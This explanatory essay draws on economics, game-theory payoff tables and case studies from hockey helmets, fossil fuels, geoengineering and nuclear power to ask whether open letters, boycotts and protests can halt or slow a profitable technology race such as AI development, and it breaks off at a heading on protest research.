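# Can public appeals halt a market-driven technology race? Evidence from cars, fossil fuels, earlier warnings and AI

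## What a technology race is and how a public appeal could affect it

A market-driven technology race is a competition in which each developer gains by moving faster than its rivals, whatever it thinks of the risk they all share. Many such races are purely good for buyers. A race becomes a public matter when speed also creates a danger that the developer does not fully bear. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision.

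People who think a technology is dangerous often respond with a public appeal, meaning an open letter, petition, protest, boycott or expert warning that aims to change what developers or governments do. Some appeals call for a permanent end to an activity, and others for a moratorium, which suspends it for a set time or until a condition is met. Because nobody has to obey an appeal, it can alter a technology's trajectory (how fast, how widely and in what form people develop and use it) only by changing what people with power over the technology want to do.

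People who debate AI compare it with cars and fossil fuels because both were profitable technologies that spread through the whole economy while experts and campaigners warned about them for decades, leaving a long record of results. AI's record is short. The best-known appeal about AI, an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, dates only from 2023.

### Hockey helmets

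Hockey helmets are the standard example of why people keep doing what they wish everyone would stop. In 1969, after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins took a stick to the head, *Newsweek* asked why professional players did not wear helmets voluntarily. Schelling (1973), an economist then at Harvard, built a general theory on the answers in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. Bobby Hull of Chicago blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule. One unnamed player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He thought that if the league made helmets compulsory, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, announced that he would wear a helmet regardless of what anybody said, but according to Schelling, Boston television viewers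 knew he did not.

Later retellings make the evidence look stronger than it is in Schelling's 1973 paper. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always voted for a helmet rule in secret ballots. Schelling's paper contains no ballot, and its evidence that players wanted a rule is one man's statement about how most of his colleagues felt.

Schelling described a group in which every member faces the same choice between a selfish option and a restrained one. Each does better by choosing the selfish option whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone chose the restrained one. This is a collective-action problem, and with many members Schelling called it a multi-person prisoner's dilemma. Members cannot escape it by unilateral restraint, which means holding back without any assurance that rivals will do the same.

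Schelling distinguished the prisoner's dilemma from a similar problem in which people merely want to match what others do, as with driving on the left or the right. They can get stuck on the worse of two customs, but once they all switch, nobody has a reason to switch back, so talking may be enough. Talking is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each member gains by defecting even when everyone else cooperates. Solving it takes coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. A public appeal is a form of talking, so whether it can work depends largely on which of these problems a given race resembles.

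Hockey players may have faced an easier problem than companies in a technology race. The National Hockey League required helmets for players who entered after June 1, 1979, and let veterans sign a waiver (Barry, 2019, *Helmet Holdouts*). In 1992 the league made helmets optional again so that television viewers could recognise the stars. Only one player took up the offer, and he put his helmet back on within about ten games (Barry, 2016, *The NHL's Five Most Memorable Gimmicks from the 1990s*). If going bareheaded had still given a real advantage, more players would presumably have tried it. A company that slows down while its rivals do not may lose its market.

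### A race between ten firms

Suppose ten identical firms can each race or hold back. A firm that races gains 5, but the damage it does reduces each of the ten firms' payoffs, including its own, by 1.

A firm that races gains 5 and adds 1 to its own losses, so it ends up 4 better off than if it had held back, whether the other nine all race or all hold back. All ten therefore race. Each gains 5 but suffers 10 in damage, so it ends at −5, when it could have ended at 0 if nobody had raced.

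Now let the public intervene.

| What happens | Firms racing | Each racer ends at | Each firm holding back ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 10 | −5 | – |
| An appeal shames each racer by 3 | 10 | −8 | – |
| An appeal persuades one firm to stop | 9 | −4 | −9 |
| Six firms hold back under a contract | 4 | +1 | −4 |
| Every racer pays a penalty of 5 | 0 | – | 0 |

If shame lowers a racing firm's payoff by 3, racing still leaves the firm 1 better off than holding back, so its conduct does not change. Persuading one firm to hold back leaves the other nine racing. That firm's payoff drops from −5 to −9, while each rival gains 1. A penalty above 4 on every firm that races stops the race, so no firm incurs the penalty.

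The row with six firms illustrates a number that Schelling called *k*, the smallest group that gains by holding back together even if everyone else carries on. Here *k* is six: five firms holding back would end at −5, no better than before. The six are better off than in the full race, but the four outside do better still, and any of the six would gain 4 by slipping out. Hence the contract. (Treaty theory starts from much the same arithmetic, with countries in place of firms.)

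Shame and penalties also add up, so an appeal that would change nothing by itself can make a weak penalty sufficient. If an appeal lowers the payoff from racing by 3 by damaging reputations, a legal penalty just above 1 is enough to deter racing. Without the appeal, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

Two simplifications in the example make the firms more willing to support the penalty than real firms might be. First, the firms are identical, so all ten would vote for it, whereas a firm that expects to win the whole market might not. Second, the firms bear all the damage. If only the public bore it, each racer would end at +5, and the ten would oppose the penalty because they would have no collective-action problem among themselves.

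Real firms choose how much to hold back as well as whether to. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong and colleagues, models this choice. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each firm can cut safety to improve its chance of finishing first, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, similarly describes AI companies all investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay about the same.

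### Routes by which an appeal could work

In the example, a firm races because racing is worth 4 to it. An appeal can work by reducing the gains from racing, raising the losses the firm expects from it, bringing in a penalty that applies to everyone, or offering a profitable alternative.

The most direct of these is to change what customers, staff or investors reward. Baron (2003) calls this private politics, in which activists press a company to change its practices without relying on lawmakers. Greenpeace used this approach against Coca-Cola over HFCs, the greenhouse gases in its drinks machines. It published a poster for people to paste on the machines, though it could have lobbied for a ban.

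Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, work out when such a campaign succeeds. The activist backs its demand with a threat of harm, such as a boycott, bad press or students who make hiring difficult, and a promise of reward, such as public praise. A company willing to bargain gives in only if the harm and reward together at least match the profit it would lose by complying. In the ten-firm race that lost profit is 4, so shame worth 3 fails. The condition also helps to explain some famous victories. In 1995 Shell gave up its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an outdated oil storage facility, after sales at its German petrol stations had fallen by as much as 40%. Greenpeace was asking Shell to dispose of one structure differently, not to leave the oil business.

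Persuading a single firm can still matter more than the table suggests. Baron and Diermeier point out that a company that has conceded bears a cost its competitors do not, so it wants them to concede too. When Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network, which had campaigned against its loans for destructive logging and mining, its chief executive offered to call the next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same. The persuaded firm in the ten-firm race, at −9, would likewise have good reason to urge its competitors to follow and to lobby for a penalty.

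Customers can restrain a race only if they learn which developers are ignoring safety precautions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models AI development with some probability that the public discovers such a developer, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing from the market in that round. Under the same assumption, a firm in the ten-firm race does better by holding back only if the chance of exposure exceeds 80%. At 80%, the expected gain from racing falls from 5 to 1, which just offsets the damage a racer does to itself. Such a high chance of exposure is hard to reach when customers cannot see the technology's dangers.

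Socially conscious investors currently put little pressure on companies by selling their shares. A sale passes the shares to someone else and takes no cash from the company, so it can hurt the company only by lowering the share price enough to make new capital more expensive. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculate that for American stocks, divestment changes the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points (0.0044 of a percentage point). The effect is small because socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of the market's wealth, and other buyers readily take the shunned shares, which behave much like other stocks. Such investors would have to make up more than 80% of the market for divestment to have a significant effect. Berk and van Binsbergen favor buying shares and using the votes instead, which requires far less money.

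A warning can also change a firm's estimate of its own risk. Contrary to a common hope, developers may keep racing even after they grasp how serious the danger is, because a firm stops only if it believes its own racing will do it more harm than good, whatever the total danger. Suppose a warning convinces all ten firms that each racer does damage of 4 to every firm, rather than the 1 they had assumed. Each firm still gains 5 by racing and loses 4 from its own racing, so all ten race on, now expecting to end at −35.

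*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models an AI race as a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between a safe step, which advances them by 1, and an unsafe step, which advances them by 1.5. The leader at the end wins a prize, but unsafe steps raise the chance that a company loses everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the outcomes of such a game when each company must be either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe companies earn 59 each, while an unsafe company with a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids losing everything. If an always-unsafe company's chance of losing everything is below about 51%, the only stable outcome is for both companies to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. Between those levels, each company does best by matching the other, so both outcomes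 are stable.

An appeal has its best chance in that middle range, where talking can solve the problem because each company needs only to believe that the other will hold back too. But with these payoffs, the range begins only when the chance of ruin exceeds one half, and the ruin has to fall on the company that took the risk. Evidence that a technology endangers bystanders does not count toward that chance.

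An appeal may instead produce a binding rule (a law, treaty or enforceable agreement) that changes all competitors' incentives at once. Campaigners do not always aim for one. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a boycott as a war of attrition in which the firm and the activists both lose money and each hopes the other will give up. Where no regulator exists, a boycott makes the firm more likely to reform itself. Where a regulator can step in, the firm is no more likely to reform during a boycott than at other times, but public regulation becomes more likely. They give the example of Nestlé, which made no credible voluntary change despite years of boycotts over its marketing of infant formula. Governments intervened, and in 2003 India effectively banned the promotions. The model has only one firm, so it does not include a race. Adding rivals would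 probably strengthen the result, because a firm that fears losing ground has another reason not to reform alone.

Finally, an appeal can create demand for a substitute, a product or method that gives most of the benefit with less of the harm. Even with no penalty for racing, a firm in the example would stop if a harmless alternative earned it more than 4. *Tilting at windmills* (2009), by Wesley Sine and Brandon Lee, found this effect in the American wind-power industry between 1978 and 1992. More people tried to start wind-energy businesses where environmental groups had more members, and the groups' direct and indirect effects were larger than the effect of the supply of windy land. Much of the groups' influence came through favourable state regulation, so the appeal still worked partly through rules.

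### Degrees of effect and the counterfactual

"Did the appeal work?" is too blunt a question, because a campaign that fails to stop a technology may still do a good deal. Five outcomes are worth telling apart:

- *Halted*: development or use stops.
- *Slowed*: the same technology arrives or spreads later.
- *Redirected*: effort moves to another form or use of it.
- *Made safer*: people go on using it at much the same pace, with less harm from each use.
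- *Unchanged*: nothing about the trajectory differs.

They can overlap. A moratorium that lapses has slowed a technology, and may have made it safer if developers used the time well.

Each outcome is a comparison with what would have happened without the appeal, which nobody can observe. The helmets show how easily a before-and-after comparison misleads. In 1969 *Newsweek* reported that players would not adopt helmets by choice, and by 1989 no more than about ten players were still bareheaded. Comparing those two years would credit the 1979 rule with the whole change, but Barry reports that only about 30% of players were still bareheaded in the season before the rule. Without it, the remaining players might have adopted helmets soon anyway, or they might have held out for decades.

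Even the claim that a measure made something safer needs this check. Head injuries in American football fell by 54% after certified helmets came in, according to a passage in the ACT Hansard, the record of the Australian Capital Territory's legislature. But according to the same passage, injuries were apparently already falling, and the sport had changed other rules at the time. Some hockey veterans thought protective gear made their game more dangerous. Harold Snepsts, who played 17 seasons, said sticks started coming up once opponents wore visors.

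An effective campaign can also look like a failure. If an industry grew fivefold but would have grown tenfold without the campaign, the sales figures show only the growth. A protest can also seem to have caused a law when both had the same cause. A shocking accident, for example, may lead to both, and the law might have passed without the protest.

Successful campaigns are a biased sample because activists choose their targets. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists campaign only where they expect the gains to outweigh the resources they use, and they press hardest on companies that are likely to yield. Companies that gave in are therefore poor evidence of how a company with far more to lose would respond.

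## The view that appeals cannot stop a technology that pays

Some people think that a campaign against a profitable technology can at most delay it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state this view most boldly in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor, whatever barriers people put in its way. Whatever anyone chooses now, they write, "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order".

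All three work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by asking software engineers to join them. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced the company, Holly Elmore, head of the campaign group PauseAI US, replied, "You are a traitor". Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but most of the argument is much older than the company.

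This view holds that an invention appears once its ingredients exist, no matter who invents it, and that those who adopt a useful invention then outcompete those who refuse it. Refusal would therefore change who builds a technology and when, but not whether anyone builds it. Scholars call this family of views technological determinism, usually as a criticism.

### Simultaneous invention

The classic evidence is a list of 148 inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, concluded from it that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. Barnett and colleagues note that in 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium without knowing of each other. They also note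 that on February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, most of the inventions on the list came within the same decade as their duplicates. Talking one inventor out of the work would therefore usually have delayed the invention by less than ten years. The gap may be even shorter for AI. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

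The list contains only inventions that somebody made, so it cannot show how many others were possible but attracted nobody. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" when the knowledge and tools exist and a good number of investigators are also working on the problem. An appeal cannot remove the knowledge, but it might draw investigators away. A determinist would answer that profit will draw them back, which makes the argument depend on competition.

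### Competition and Japan's firearms

Allan Dafoe, who wrote a doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that competition pushes groups to adopt new technologies. Responding to the common objection that a technology only opens a door, he said that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology, but if another group gains an advantage from it, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the second.

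Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, the government brought everyone who could make firearms to one place and paid them not to, until the country had lost the skill. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the United States arrived with steamships, demonstrated what their cannons could do, and promised to come back with more ships. Within about 15 years Japan had overthrown its old order and set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

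Dafoe does not think competition determines everything. He observes that researchers who study single inventions closely find people making choices, while those who look across centuries find trends that nobody seems to control. He thinks both can be right at their own scale, much as wind explains the ripples on a sea and the Moon explains its tides. Competitive pressure also varies. Japan could resist it for so long partly because an island is hard to invade, and Dafoe says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

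A 200-year delay is very long by the standards of an appeal. Japan's refusal was also a government policy, which its rivals never shared. The case is good evidence that one country cannot refuse a powerful technology forever while others develop it, and the leaders of AI companies tend to say the same about stopping alone. But Japan's case doesn't show what happens when all the competitors refuse together.

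### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a more cautious version of the idea in *The Future of Humanity*. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if nobody gives a technology priority, general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making it easier to develop, until "even a tiny effort will succeed". This makes a permanent ban difficult to maintain, because the effort needed to break it keeps shrinking and enforcement has to keep improving.

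But Bostrom claims much less than Barnett and colleagues do. His conjecture sets no dates, so it is compatible with a history in which the Industrial Revolution came at a very different time, or never came and inventions arrived gradually instead. Obtaining a capability also does not mean that anyone will use it, so campaigners could permanently stop all use of a technology without making the conjecture false.

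Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible yet too hard to reach, however long people tried, or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so. While research continues, nobody can observe that a technology will never be developed, so no campaign could refute the conjecture, however long its success lasted.

### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and cloning

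Barnett and colleagues make a more testable claim, which is that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They then address two cases in which people seem to have refused a technology.

The first is nuclear power, which the United States nearly gave up. Barnett and colleagues reply that giving it up was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do the same job for nearly the same price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They think human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but that it is too early to tell, because cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

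They also cite three restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

In the three failures, as in the Japanese case, some governments tried to hold back a technology that people elsewhere were free to use. These cases show that partial bans do not fully contain a technology. Nuclear weapons are a mixed case too. Only nine countries have them, and several others that could build them have chosen not to. How widely a technology spreads matters a good deal to the people it endangers, although Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that their claim is about whether a technology exists, not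 how many countries own it.

If people abandon a technology, a determinist can defend the claim by saying that the technology had a substitute, that its advantages came too slowly, or that not enough time has passed. Any of these replies may be true, and a claim with conditions can still be tested, but the conditions have to be set before anyone looks at the outcome. A fair counterexample would be every competitor giving up, for several generations, a technology with large, immediate advantages and no close substitute. Barnett and colleagues do not say how many generations would be enough.

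Whether a technology pays can also depend on the campaign against it. In the ten-firm race, shame and penalties lowered the payoff from racing. If a campaign makes a technology unprofitable, a determinist cannot dismiss the case on the grounds that the technology did not pay. A determinist could better argue that some advantages are too big for any campaign to offset, which is plausible for some technologies but has to be shown for each.

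Nuclear weapons raise a further problem because governments, not markets, paid for them, and did so for military reasons. They are therefore evidence about arms races and only indirectly about commercial ones. Dafoe's theory covers both, since he treats military and economic competition as parts of the same pressure, but appeals face different obstacles in each. A government can end its own weapons programme by cutting the budget, whereas a profitable product has many possible backers. But campaigners against a commercial product can ask the state to ban it, and a ban is much harder to win when the state itself wants the technology.

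### Delay and steering

Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Of the five outcomes, they rule out *halted* and leave room for *slowed* and *made safer*. For AI they also rule out one kind of *redirected* that many people hope for, in which companies build tools that help workers but not agents that replace them. They think companies will build the agents because agents are worth more than tools. For example, someone still has to be in the room to use a better vacuum cleaner, while robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there.

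Separately, they oppose delay because they expect full automation to bring great wealth and medical cures. The blogger keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but objects that they give the claim about benefits only "a paragraph and a half", without evidence or argument. That claim doesn't follow from inevitability, and someone who thinks full automation is inevitable but harmful has good reason to want it later.

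Others think people can do more than delay. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers Barnett and colleagues by defending differential technological development, or bringing safer or protective technologies forward relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe supports the idea and gives the example of the seat belt, which someone could in principle have invented before the car. But he lists reasons why it is hard. Someone has to find two workable paths, at least one of which the market is not already pursuing, and predict where each leads.

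The market may also have produced the safer technology anyway. People worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method also made AI assistants much more useful. Dafoe suggests that even without any investment in safety, commercial demand might have produced such methods about two years later. He concludes that safety advocates should work on problems that companies would not otherwise solve in time.

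Dotson (2015) examines how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and treats that belief as a threat to democracy. The belief can also be self-fulfilling. In the middle range of the two-company game described earlier, a company that is sure its rival will race has a reason to race too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the belief makes no difference because the company would race anyway.

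### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

Even if somebody is bound to build a technology, the danger may depend on how the race to build it goes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the technical report behind the 2016 article, works out how the two are related.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's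 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs a greater risk, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

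*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at total safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take bigger risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins, and with a lead of *Δ* it can maintain a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more cautious than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it.

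The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge generally increase the danger here. So does a lower *μ*, which means that skipping precautions counts for more and skill for less. When *μ* is close to 0, teams take no precautions. But if teams know only their own capabilities and *μ* is high, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

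The model assumes that no team can decline to race and that somebody always wins, so it is not evidence of inevitability. It does suggest that an appeal could make a race safer without stopping it. If one of five bitter rivals that know nothing about capabilities drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. But real teams differ in ways that the model leaves out. A company that listens to an appeal is probably more careful than most, and its departure could leave the race to more reckless ones.

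The result about knowledge complicates campaigners' case for more openness from AI companies, but it applies only to knowledge of who is ahead. The model does not cover openness about the precautions each company takes.

### Collingridge's dilemma

An appeal also has to come at the right time. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*). By the time people know what harm a technology does, it has become part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. The car was one of his examples. In 1908 its design was still easy to change, but nobody could have predicted its effect on the air. An early appeal therefore lacks evidence of harm, and waiting for that evidence means facing lock-in, the growing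 difficulty of leaving a technology once infrastructure, skills and habits depend on it.

The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have managed risks better when they already understood how the harm occurs, even if the technology was new. They have also done better when they could build precautions into equipment and official routines, and when the danger came from the research itself. They have struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with technologies whose capabilities are broad and hard to define.

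Collingridge's dilemma and technological determinism both suggest that appeals are weak, but the two are hard to reconcile. Lock-in matters most if an early choice could have led to a different outcome. Dafoe suspects that people overstate lock-in, because the path that won was often the cheaper or more useful one. If so, an early appeal can achieve less, but a late one has less lock-in to overcome once a better alternative appears.

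Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. Because people predict the effects of technology badly, he wanted them to prefer decisions they could later reverse or correct. This advice is hard to follow in a race. Keeping a technology easy to change can take time and money, and Collingridge counted competition among the things that make mature technologies inflexible.

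## The view that public pressure has stopped profitable technologies

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that refusing a technology is ordinary, whereas determinists treat it as an exception that needs explaining. She also argues that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". She lists valuable technologies that she guesses people have held back drastically because of worries about safety or ethics. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have done almost nothing to pursue human cloning, without any explicit agreement to avoid it.

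Some technologies take a long time to develop even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay suggests that a huge potential benefit can create surprisingly little pressure to develop a technology, so campaigners may have less to overcome than determinists suppose. It is not evidence that appeals work, since nobody appealed against penicillin.

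A case supports Grace's view only if people had a large incentive to pursue a feasible technology and left it alone out of concern for others. AI Impacts looked for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects situations in which somebody might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. According to its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, it had investigated the three cases below by October 2023. The list also names eleven candidates it had not investigated, including airships and recreational drugs.

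| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition, accidents |
| Challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Cautious ethics boards |

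Geoengineering here means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which can be faster than waiting for people to catch the disease.

### Who would have earned the money

The weakest premise is that the incentive was large. The trillions in the table are benefits to humanity, and no company could have collected more than a small fraction of them. A company that cooled the climate, for example, could not charge everyone who benefited. Faster trials would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more from them, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly.

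Rick Korzekwa, who drew general lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, acknowledges that he can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this uncertainty "the biggest reason for doubt" about the cases. In a dangerous race, the developer keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm. Decision-makers in geoengineering and challenge trials had much less to lose by holding back, because most of the benefit would have gone to other people.

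Korzekwa's partial reply is that drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so they would value a quicker method, and that governments value public health enough to spend heavily on it. These incentives are real, but they differ from those of a company that expects its rivals to take its market. GM crops are a better test because seed companies expected to sell them at a profit.

### Whether the technology would have worked

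People may also have refused a technology that would have failed anyway. Governments that could gain from geoengineering say there is too little research on whether it is feasible and safe, and opponents of experiments point out that nobody has shown it to be safe. This evidence is missing partly because opponents have blocked even small experiments, so nobody knows how much value the world has turned down.

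Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, thinks people are too quick to assume that an abandoned technology was never viable. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people remember the weapons that were built better than the plans that were abandoned, so restraint looks rarer than it was. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, for example, and gave up most of them. His other cases include nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains and a Soviet forerunner of the internet.

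Most of the deliberate refusals on this long list are government projects, and officials often dropped them because of cost, infighting or diplomacy. Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, national standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". He shows that many technologies are avoidable, which counts against strict determinism, but he doesn't show that the public played much of a role in stopping them.

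Opposition can also make a technology unprofitable later. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a roughly constant fraction each time its total output doubles. If opponents keep output low, the cost stays high. Korzekwa thinks this happened to nuclear power after about 1970.

### Delay and refusal

Several of these refusals turned out to be delays. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, and eventually ran one for COVID-19, after regulators had approved several vaccines. The ban on strep A vaccine trials ended. In the terms used for judging appeals, these technologies were slowed rather than stopped.

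Grace replies that people wrongly treat any delay that cannot last forever as worthless. An extra year gives safety researchers more time to work, and politics and public opinion can change a great deal in that time. This is a good answer to the claim that delay is pointless. It doesn't show that people can permanently refuse a technology with large rewards, but Grace's argument doesn't depend on that.

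### Whether an appeal was the cause

Concern for others can restrain a technology without any public appeal. Climate scientists long treated geoengineering as taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years. One respected person could end the restraint because so few people had been maintaining it.

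Public pressure played a larger part in limiting challenge trials. Backlash against early trials helped produce today's ethics standards, and a 1974 American law created the boards that enforce them. A board takes the blame if it approves a study that goes badly but gets little credit for one that goes well, so it has a reason to stay cautious long after the public has lost interest.

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Charlie Harrison (2023) estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome in six case studies: geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, GM crops and CFCs, the chemicals that destroy ozone. Harrison chose the cases by asking who was developing the technology, what it was worth to them, and whether opponents feared a catastrophe. Harrison rejected the usual comparison between AI and electricity or other general-purpose technologies.

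| Outcome | Increase in its chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx geoengineering test | 30–60 |
| Europe's informal moratorium on GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
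| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

The figures are one person's judgement after two to five hours of research on each case, and Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, warns that they may contain errors. Even so, the figures are modest, with ranges that extend above 50 points only for British climate policy and SCoPEx.

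The two geoengineering tests show why the estimates differ. Harvard researchers planned a SCoPEx trial flight over northern Sweden in 2021 that would not release any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council published a letter demanding that they cancel it. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place. The team behind SPICE, a British project, postponed a test in September 2011, partly because it expected opposition, and more than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter against it. But several of the project's engineers had applied for a patent on a balloon, and the lead scientist blamed that conflict of interest when the team cancelled the test in 2012. Harrison points out that universities ran both projects and are probably easier to embarrass than large companies with money already invested.

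A more serious problem is that Harrison picked cases in which protest might have made a difference. Such a sample can show that protest sometimes matters, but not how often it fails. Maas's point about forgotten technologies doesn't fix this, because failed campaigns are easy to forget too. Finding a success rate would require a list of campaigns chosen without regard to how they ended.

### How rivals might hold back without a treaty

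If one developer gives in to public pressure, its rivals can carry on. Grace thinks people exaggerate this difficulty because they picture every race as a prisoner's dilemma. She observes that almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because doing so is bad for the person who eats it. If a technology is likely enough to ruin its own developer, good information might be enough to stop development.

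She illustrates this with a two-player game. A player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. If building brings ruin, each player loses 10, plus the 1 if they built.

| You | Your rival | No chance of ruin | 50% chance of ruin | Certain ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Hold back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Holds back | +9 | −1 | −11 |
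| Hold back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the two-company AI race described earlier, each player does best by copying the other when the chance of ruin is in a middle range, here 45% to 90%.

Grace says she made up the numbers, and the thresholds change with them. Developers also act on their own estimate of the danger. If campaigners put the chance of ruin at 60% and a company puts it at 5%, the company sees an ordinary arms race and builds. Grace also expects stigma and similar local laws to spread from country to country without central organisation. That could happen even if developers are unconvinced, but it depends on whether the public can change opinion and policy.

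### What research on protests finds

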